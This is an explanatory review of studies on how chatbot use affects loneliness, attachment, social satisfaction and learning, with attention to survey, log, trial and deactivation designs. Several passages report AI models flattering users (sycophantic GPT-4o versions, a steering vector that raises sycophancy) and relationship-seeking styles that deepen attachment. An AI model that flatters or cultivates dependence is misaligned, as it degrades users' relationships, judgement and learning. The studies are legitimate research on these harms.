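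Folk and Dunn found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is more stable, so a change in technology use should affect passing feelings of isolation before it affects a person's whole self-image. This is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure than a full scale, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The finding that chatbots increase isolation needs to be tested in a further study, with its main measure specified in advance.

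Interpreting *b* as a causal effect requires strong assumptions, including that the previous loneliness score accounts for all the lasting differences between people that matter. If shy people are always lonelier and always use chatbots more, and the survey measures loneliness imperfectly, *b* can be positive even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A version with "random intercepts" deals with this by giving each person their own long-run level. It tests whether people who used the technology more than usual *for them* were later lonelier than usual for them. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to four surveys of 1,923 older Dutch adults over about ten years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (a standardized coefficient of −0.07), while loneliness did not predict later use.

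Random intercepts don't control for confounders that change over time. Someone who loses a job in February may, as a result, start talking to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier by June. Folk and Dunn asked about some major life events, including breakups and moving house, and found that such events did not predict greater chatbot use. They are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but no questionnaire can list everything that might. The gap between surveys also has to suit the timescale of the effect. If a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening and deepens it over two years, surveys four months apart may miss both effects. For reasons like these, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which used a cross-lagged model with three surveys, describes its results as predictive associations, not causal effects.

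Even a study with two surveys may not measure a possible cause before its effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second, and those who used them intensively in the second survey reported lower well-being in that same survey, even after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect association in which people one standard deviation higher in intensity in the first survey were 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being in the second. Apart from this indirect association, intensity in the first survey had no significant link with later well-being.

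The second link, however, comes from a single survey in which participants reported their current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being together. Someone might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more because their partner left halfway through the year, and they would still fit the model. The study shows that heavy use tends to persist, which matters for dependence, but it gives much weaker evidence that chatbot companionship lowers well-being by replacing human contact.

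### Who comes back

Only 439 of the 1,182 people in this panel (37.1%) completed the second survey. Most of the rest had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and could not be contacted. Those who dropped out tended to report higher well-being and more intensive chatbot use at the start.

Selective dropout like this can change a survey's average even when no one's well-being changes. For example, the well-being of 100 users might stay constant all year, with 50 of them at 6 and 50 at 4. If 15 of the happier half and 35 of the less happy half return, the average falls from 5 to 4.6. Comparing each person with their own earlier score solves this problem, but it doesn't correct for dropout that depends on how people's year went. If heavy users who were doing well lost interest in surveys while those who were doing badly kept answering, heavy use would look more harmful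 than it was.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection correction, which estimates how far the people who returned differ in ways the researchers did not measure. It starts from two equations:

A person returns if *γZ* + *u* > 0

*Y* = *βX* + *e*

*Z* stands for the measured characteristics that predict returning, and *X* for those that predict well-being, *Y*. The terms *u* and *e* contain everything unmeasured. If *u* and *e* are correlated, *e* does not average zero among those who return. Its average is *ρσλ*, where *ρ* is the correlation, *σ* is the spread of *e*, and *λ* is calculated from each person's predicted chance of returning. *λ* is largest for people who were unlikely to return but did. Adding *λ* to the equation for well-being removes the bias if the assumptions hold.

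The standard version assumes that *u* and *e* together follow a normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable in *Z* that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their later well-being. The best candidate here is the number of tasks a person had previously completed to clients' satisfaction on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning. This number plausibly reflects mostly a habit of doing paid surveys. But if people do many surveys because they are short of money or stuck at home, their well-being may also develop differently, and the correction could then leave bias in place or even add some. This can't be checked, because nobody knows how the 743 people who did not return were feeling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

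Surveys of groups other than Character.AI users also lose participants on this scale. According to Hedrih, 979 of the 2,149 people in Folk and Dunn's study completed all four surveys.

### What observation does better than trials

Despite these weaknesses, observation can still detect what a trial would probably miss. If visible reality distortion occurs in 0.048% of conversations, a trial that collected 30,000 conversations would yield about 14 cases on average, split between its conditions. Sharma and colleagues had about 720. They could also describe patterns that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, such as users keeping "memory files" to give an AI partner the same identity and shared history in every new chat.

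Records also show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode over three months. Among those with enough days of use to estimate a trend, emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the increase. But they now know the group exists and roughly how to find it, which would help in recruiting for a trial.

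Logs accumulate continuously, so researchers can use them to spot trends soon after they start. In conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer simple errors for people to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

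A developer that sees such a rise faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A sensible first step would be to run the old and new models on the same prompts, which takes days and would show whether the model's own behaviour had changed. If it had, the developer would have good reason to start a trial and to correct the behaviour without waiting for the results.

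## Randomized trials that last for weeks

Random assignment balances, on average, the confounders that weaken surveys and logs. These include later events such as breakups and lost jobs, unless the chatbot causes them. Running the trial for weeks gives effects time to build up, or to wear off as the novelty fades. However, participants use the AI partly because researchers ask them to, so how to interpret the result depends heavily on the design details.

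### From recruitment to follow-up

A trial measures effects on the kind of people who took part. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied how friend-like AI affects the general public, so its 2,028 UK adults matched the census on age, gender and race. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university, many of whom had presumably just left their friends behind. Such students have more loneliness for a chatbot to relieve, but they can also make friends more easily than most people, so the result may not hold for a retired widower.

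Participants next answer the outcome questions once before anyone assigns them to a group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), specifies a main equation that, leaving out background variables such as age, is

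*Y*(after) = *α* + *β* · *T* + *γ* · *Y*(before) + error

*T* is 1 for people asked to talk to the AI and 0 for everyone else, so *β* is the average effect of being asked. Random assignment already prevents confounding, but including *Y*(before) makes the estimate of *β* more precise because it accounts for much of the variation in how lonely people already were.

Some outcomes can't be measured before a trial starts. People can't rate their dependence on a chatbot they haven't used yet, so the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues used dependence scores from the end of the first week as the baseline. The measured change therefore excludes any dependence that formed during that week.

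Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of ChatGPT mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and conversation type (any topic, a set personal topic each day, or a set non-personal one). In this factorial design, every participant contributes to both the comparison of modes and the comparison of conversation types, with about 327 people in each mode and about 327 in each type. But only about 109 people had any one combination, so the trial was much weaker at showing whether, say, an engaging voice matters more when the topic is personal.

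Researchers must also keep participants in the condition they were assigned. Fréget and colleagues gave up most of this control. Participants chose their own AI tool and kept their own count of the days they used it. This is close to ordinary life, but the researchers never saw the conversations, so they don't know what the AI said.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how warm or cold the AI was, because a participant can override a written instruction by asking the chatbot to change. Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers, which later layers turn into a reply. The researchers trained a further list, the steering vector, that makes the model friendlier and more personal when added to those numbers. When they simulated requests to change, models that relied on written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking,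 while the model with the steering vector shifted by less than 0.25 points.

Repeated measurement during a trial shows when an effect appears. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked about the conversation after each session, about social life and advice-seeking every week, and about slower-moving traits only at the start and end. The weekly answers showed that one of the main effects was present early and persisted. A single survey at the end could not have ruled out that it had grown over the three weeks.

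Fewer trials follow participants after the last session. Kirk and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 1,506 other people talked to the AI once and answered questions again about a month later. Li and colleagues looked at who kept up the routine once they no longer had to. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had texted a chatbot.

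### When people choose their own dose

Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes, with individual averages ranging from about 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores.

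The link between longer conversations and loneliness is observational, even though the trial was randomized. Researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text, but participants chose how long to talk, so a breakup in the second week could explain both someone's longer conversations and their loneliness. To find out whether long sessions cause harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to, say, 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

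The reported effects of the assigned conditions changed between two versions of the paper. The March 2025 abstract reported that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. It also reported that talking about personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The October 2025 abstract reports no significant effect of any condition, and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

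The March analysis had a weakness that can produce differences out of nothing. It compared the modes while holding daily minutes constant, but the mode itself affected the minutes. People with text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with the engaging voice 6.16. Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk for two minutes longer, and that people having a bad month also talk for two minutes longer:

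| | Good month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Voice | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

If, among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users a good one, voice will appear to reduce loneliness whether or not it does. The safe comparison is between everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

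Loneliness also fell slightly across the conditions over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop. The lack of such a group also limits the null result for the conditions, since comparing voice with text can't reveal an effect that both share.

### Five doses of friendliness

Researchers can use a steering vector to adjust how strongly a model shows a behaviour. Kirk and colleagues multiplied theirs by a number *λ* and randomly assigned each participant to one of five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). At *λ* = 1 the model made jokes, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experience. At *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether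 participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

Plotting an outcome against the dose gives a dose-response curve. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

If *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ and *b*₃ are negative, the outcome rises with the dose, reaches a peak and then falls. With the invented values *a* = 50, *b*₁ = 6, *b*₂ = −3 and *b*₃ = −4, the five doses from −1 to 1 give scores of 45, 46.75, 50, 51.75 and 49. Researchers who tested only the default model (dose 0) and the warmest one (dose 1) would compare 50 with 49, miss the peak at 0.5 and conclude that warmth makes little difference.

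The real curves had this shape for how engaging people found the AI and how attached they became to it, peaking at about *λ* = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also used a model to score the replies of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

The comparison to a drug dose is imperfect because *λ* changes more than the model's friendliness. Raising it from −1.5 to 1.5 (a slightly wider range than participants saw) also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants with a friendly model therefore also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

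### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting came from asking participants each week to rate, from 0 to 100, how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

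In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people got used to them, an effect called habituation. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like versions they had not much liked at first. Ratings from a single conversation will therefore overstate how much more people will enjoy the relationship-seeking versions a month later, which is a problem for training on such ratings.

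Wanting, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness that the week's conversations were over was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in all conditions, but faster with those versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. The question may have meant something different to them when no more conversations would follow, so the evidence that attachment grew steadily is weaker than the average trend suggests. Relationship-seeking versions also raised people's stated likelihood of looking for AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A single conversation with such a version had no significant effect on this a month later.

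The researchers added a test of behaviour because rating one's sadness takes little effort. When the study ended, participants could either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). But the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest model, some perhaps only out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Politeness alone doesn't easily explain that difference, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

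To describe individual risk, Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose wanting rose while their liking fell. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. They then calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The number was 23 for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, when people had both a relationship-seeking AI and personal conversations. "Harm" is a strong word for this outcome because the pattern depends on the direction of two trends, not their severity. Someone could show it without losing an hour's sleep or seeing a friend less often.

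The model's friendliness made no detectable difference on measures of emotional or social health. Effects are the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the spread of scores. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the effect of relationship-seeking AI was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect over four weeks very unlikely. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, with no sign that dropout differed between conditions, so dropout is unlikely to explain the lack of a large effect.

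The topic mattered slightly more than the model's manner. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues think the personal group may have missed a benefit rather than been directly harmed, because they did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, while the policy group did better. However, the people who talked to the AI once were in a separate experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two. Discussing policy for a month may also be more cheerful than discussing personal worries.

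### Affirmation and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how sycophantic AI affects people's other relationships. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Because the model tended to affirm people even without instructions to do so, the neutral version used a second pass to remove affirming language from each reply before the participant saw it.

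After three weeks of conversations about personal dilemmas, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral version (0.19 SD). The sycophantic AI's users were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). An effect of this size is hard to see in individuals, since in a random pair with one person from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

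The time people spent with others did not change (−0.03 SD). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In support of this, people who used the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the trial did not randomize how understood people felt, so this evidence is correlational.

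There are also reasons to be cautious about the main results. Three of the four primary outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average) showed no significant effect, and social satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which affirmation could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The average effect may be smaller in everyday use, where many questions carry no such risk. But it may also be larger, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations and participants had only 12 sessions, which is few for a heavy user.

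A separate experiment tested whether people would avoid sycophancy if they could. Five hundred people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So letting users choose a personality probably won't protect them by itself.

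Participants made that choice after three exchanges with each version, when novelty is at its height. The findings of Kirk and colleagues suggest that the preference might weaken with time. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the AI over three weeks, and that this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, whereas perceived understanding fell in the Kirk trial. The two teams used different models and asked different questions, and half of Kirk's participants were discussing policy, so it is still unclear whether people tire of an AI that flatters them.

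### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

Some trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, others that they leave it unchanged or make it worse. The most favourable results come from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that one 15-minute conversation with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. A chatbot that was helpful without empathy had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. People also felt less lonely when they had such a conversation every day for a week.

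Li and colleagues assigned students to text a caring chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely than before. The chatbot improved students' moods right after a conversation, but its users ended up as lonely as the students who kept a journal, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The researchers suspect that caring for someone else helps relieve loneliness.

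The French trial by Fréget and colleagues was much larger. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts it at 12,365 people. People asked to talk to an AI daily became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. The researchers had set out opposing predictions beforehand: the conversations might help people work through their concerns or encourage them to brood, and might support their relationships or replace them. The results fit the predictions that the conversations would encourage brooding and replace relationships.

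| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults | Caring chatbot, 15 minutes a day | 1 week | Less lonely after conversations |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 2 weeks | Less lonely only with a fellow student |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | Sycophantic or neutral AI | 3 weeks | Less satisfied with social contact |
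| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Voice or text, three types of topic | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Friendlier or colder AI | 4 weeks | No detectable difference in health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Daily personal talks or life as usual | 4 weeks | Lonelier |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because researchers asked about loneliness at different times. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 6 out of 10 every evening, drops to 4 while she talks to a chatbot, and is back at 6 by the next morning. Researchers would find a 2-point drop every day if they asked her just before and after each conversation, but no change if they asked about her life in general at the start and end of two weeks. Both results would be correct, and the chatbots in the De Freitas and Li trials, both designed to be caring, may have had much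 the same effect.

Some of the harm in the French trial may also have come from the daily task itself. The control group had no such task and, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), continued their usual use of AI. The other group had to think about their feelings and problems every day for a month, which might make some people feel worse even if they wrote in a notebook instead of talking to an AI. In the Kirk trial, people who discussed personal matters had slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed policy with the same AI, which fits this explanation. A third group in France, asked to write about personal matters for as long as the others talked, would have shown how much of the harm was due to the AI. Brooding is a less obvious explanation for the extra dinners alone. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*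 (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, though most of them had used AI mainly for practical tasks.

These trials typically assigned 5 to 15 minutes of chatbot use, or eight to ten messages in the student trial, and none assigned hours a day. The French participants may have had even less, because some may not have followed the instruction. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed it (an intention-to-treat analysis). This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the effect. If only half of a group talks to the AI because of the instruction, and the instruction affects nobody in any other way, an average effect of 0.05 SD across the group means an average effect of 0.10 SD on that half.

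Differences between the samples could matter just as much. In a French pilot study, the median loneliness score was about 5 on a scale from 3 to 9. People who start at 3 can become lonelier on that scale but not less lonely, while very lonely people have more room to improve. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research on severely lonely students in China, whose loneliness fell more over five months with the companion chatbot Replika than with standard psychological support. A chatbot may help very lonely people and still slightly harm the average adult.

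The sample sizes also limit how much the results conflict. Fréget and colleagues calculated that with 8,000 people they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. By the same calculation, Li and colleagues, with about 99 students in each group, could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD, so their null result for the chatbot is compatible with a small harm or a modest benefit. Because the French trial could detect much smaller effects, the ones its researchers call "consistently adverse" need not be large. An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that nearly everyone became very slightly lonelier, or that 6% of people became lonelier by a full standard deviation while the rest did not change.

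## Taking the AI away from people who already use it

The French trial measured what happened when people added a daily personal conversation with an AI to their lives. For someone who has already used ChatGPT every day for two years, the practical question is what would happen if they stopped. A deactivation study tests this by randomly assigning some existing users to give up the AI for a set time. The method comes from research on social media, and Zhao and colleagues note that giving up social media can lead people to socialize more offline.

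Researchers have more need of studies that take AI away from its users as people who have never used it become scarce. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that more than 80% of students at their American college already used AI in spring 2025. The remaining students may be unusual in ways that affect the result, so giving them a chatbot may reveal little about ordinary users. Taking AI away also shows what users can do without it. A student with a chatbot can hand in excellent proofs even if she couldn't write one herself, so only a test without the chatbot can measure her own ability.

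Giving up the AI does not return people to the life they would have had without it. Suppose a man's loneliness is 5 out of 10 after two years with a chatbot, and would have been 4 if he had never used one. When he stops for two weeks, it falls only to 4.8, because that is too little time to revive the friendships that lapsed. A deactivation study would find an effect of 0.2 when the full effect is 1. If he instead spent the two weeks missing the chatbot, his loneliness might rise to 5.3, and the chatbot would seem to have made him less lonely.

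### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for pay. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. Because the one-day comparison group also had to take a break, its members had less reason to drop out or to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

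A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes messages sent from a phone. Participants answered five surveys and short daily ones, and the researchers surveyed them again two weeks after the break.

Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (0.10 SD). They reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD), and the gap in daily social interactions widened as the break went on. Their emotional state and the time they spent working did not change significantly. The researchers had planned to compare the groups only at the end of the break, but their main analysis used all the surveys taken during it. An analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

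The likely explanation is that people ask a chatbot things they would otherwise ask one another. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for something they would have sought from AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more minutes a day. This could be because effects build up as habits form, or because long-standing users differ from newer ones in other ways.

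Everyone in the study knew which group they were in, and the social outcomes are all self-reported. People who gave up AI for two weeks may notice, or want to notice, that they are seeing more of their friends. But if they were only giving hopeful answers, their reported mood should have improved too, and it didn't. The follow-up survey is more concerning. People from the two-week group said they were still using AI much less than the others (0.43 SD for time spent), but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly. The usage data may be too noisy to show a real reduction, or people may have overstated how much they had changed, which would cast doubt on their other answers too.

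Loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group at the follow-up. If these people had gone back to their old use of AI, the effect must have come from something that outlasted the break, such as revived friendships. The difference may also partly reflect who answered the follow-up, since only 442 of the 625 people did and dropout during the study had been uneven between the groups.

The extension could not block anything on a phone or detect the use of another company's app there. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% kept to the break completely, according to the extension and their own reports. Lapses by the rest dilute the measured effect. A more serious limitation for studying dependence is that people who can't face two weeks without AI are unlikely to sign up, so the trial probably missed many of the people who would find stopping hardest.

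### Withdrawing help within a session

Researchers can also take the AI away after a few minutes and see how people manage without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) had people work through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a side panel for the first 12. The model already had each solution, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up. Two more experiments used the same design, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension.

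| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 of 354 | 57% / 74% (−0.45 SD) | 20% / 11% (0.27 SD) |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 of 667 | 71% / 77% (−0.20 SD) | 10% / 7% (0.10 SD, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 of 201 | 76% / 89% (−0.42 SD) | 8% / 1% (0.42 SD) |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers, even if they could not do fractions. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. Liu and colleagues noticed this and selected people for the second experiment using a pretest that everyone took unaided. The effect on solving fell by more than half, and the effect on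 skipping was no longer clear.

The remaining explanation is probably a lack of practice. By the final problems, the comparison group had worked through a series of fraction problems by themselves, while most of the AI group (61% in the second experiment, by their own account) had mainly asked for answers. That difference could open a gap even if no one forgot anything. Skipping is harder to interpret. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by skipping, and they may have skipped out of annoyance at losing a helper that answered at once. The second experiment also took a panel away from the comparison group, but that panel only held solutions they had already seen. A test the next day would show whether the reluctance lasts, but Liu and colleagues tested people only right after the removal.

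### Learning something new with an AI

Most adults can do without fractions, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a skill that matters at work. Fifty-two software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

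The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster. With only 26 people in each group, the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

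Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and watched recordings of participants' screens. People taking an unassisted test may use AI if nobody supervises them.

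*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest classroom trial among these studies, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a chatbot like ChatGPT, or with a version designed to give hints. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice. In the exam they scored 17% lower (about 0.2 SD), though they did not think they had learned less.

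Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. Cheating may explain some of this gain, because more of the students who had used AI broke the rules during the test. The researchers estimate that it accounts for about a fifth. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 0.21 SD, which just missed statistical significance. They also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 SD, although many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors.

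The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the Turkish classes, pupils practised for the exam by solving problems, and the chatbot could solve them for the pupils. The undergraduates needed to understand a subject, and they used AI most often to explain it. They also had a fixed amount of time and a chance of a prize for correct test answers, so they could use the time they saved on writing to read. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a reason to hand the work to the AI.

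These experiments gave people AI for an hour or a few classes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI and later did a task unaided. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly, so the average may hide gains for some and losses for others.

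### Hints instead of answers

The Turkish pupils whose chatbot gave hints scored 127% higher than the book group in practice, but almost exactly the same in the exam. So the harm seems to come from getting answers. However, the hint chatbot also had the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The ordinary one was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer, so its mistakes might have misled pupils. But it did not harm exam scores significantly more on problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, which suggests that copying was the main cause.

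People who choose to ask for hints also do better. In the second fractions experiment, those who mostly asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems, while those who asked for answers solved 65%. In Shen and Tamkin's study of developers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the average for the group without AI, and the four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. But participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, and people who want to understand something may learn more with any tool.

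Randomized evidence is therefore more useful here, and it mostly agrees. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that steered some learners away from taking answers from the AI, for example by withholding solutions or requiring notes. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Demanding more effort can also fail. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial in which students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only questions to reflect on. Beginners may not know how to act on a question alone.

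### Why usage records miss new skills

Developers have records of millions of conversations, and it would be convenient if these showed whether people were learning. Fan argues that they can't, because of what she calls the stock–formation gap. Records show people using skills they already have (the stock), but not whether anyone is acquiring new ones (formation). An experienced programmer and a beginner can ask for the same function and get the same code. The experienced one saves an hour, while the beginner may have missed the hour in which she would have learned to write it. In Fan's notation, the missing quantity is

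Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

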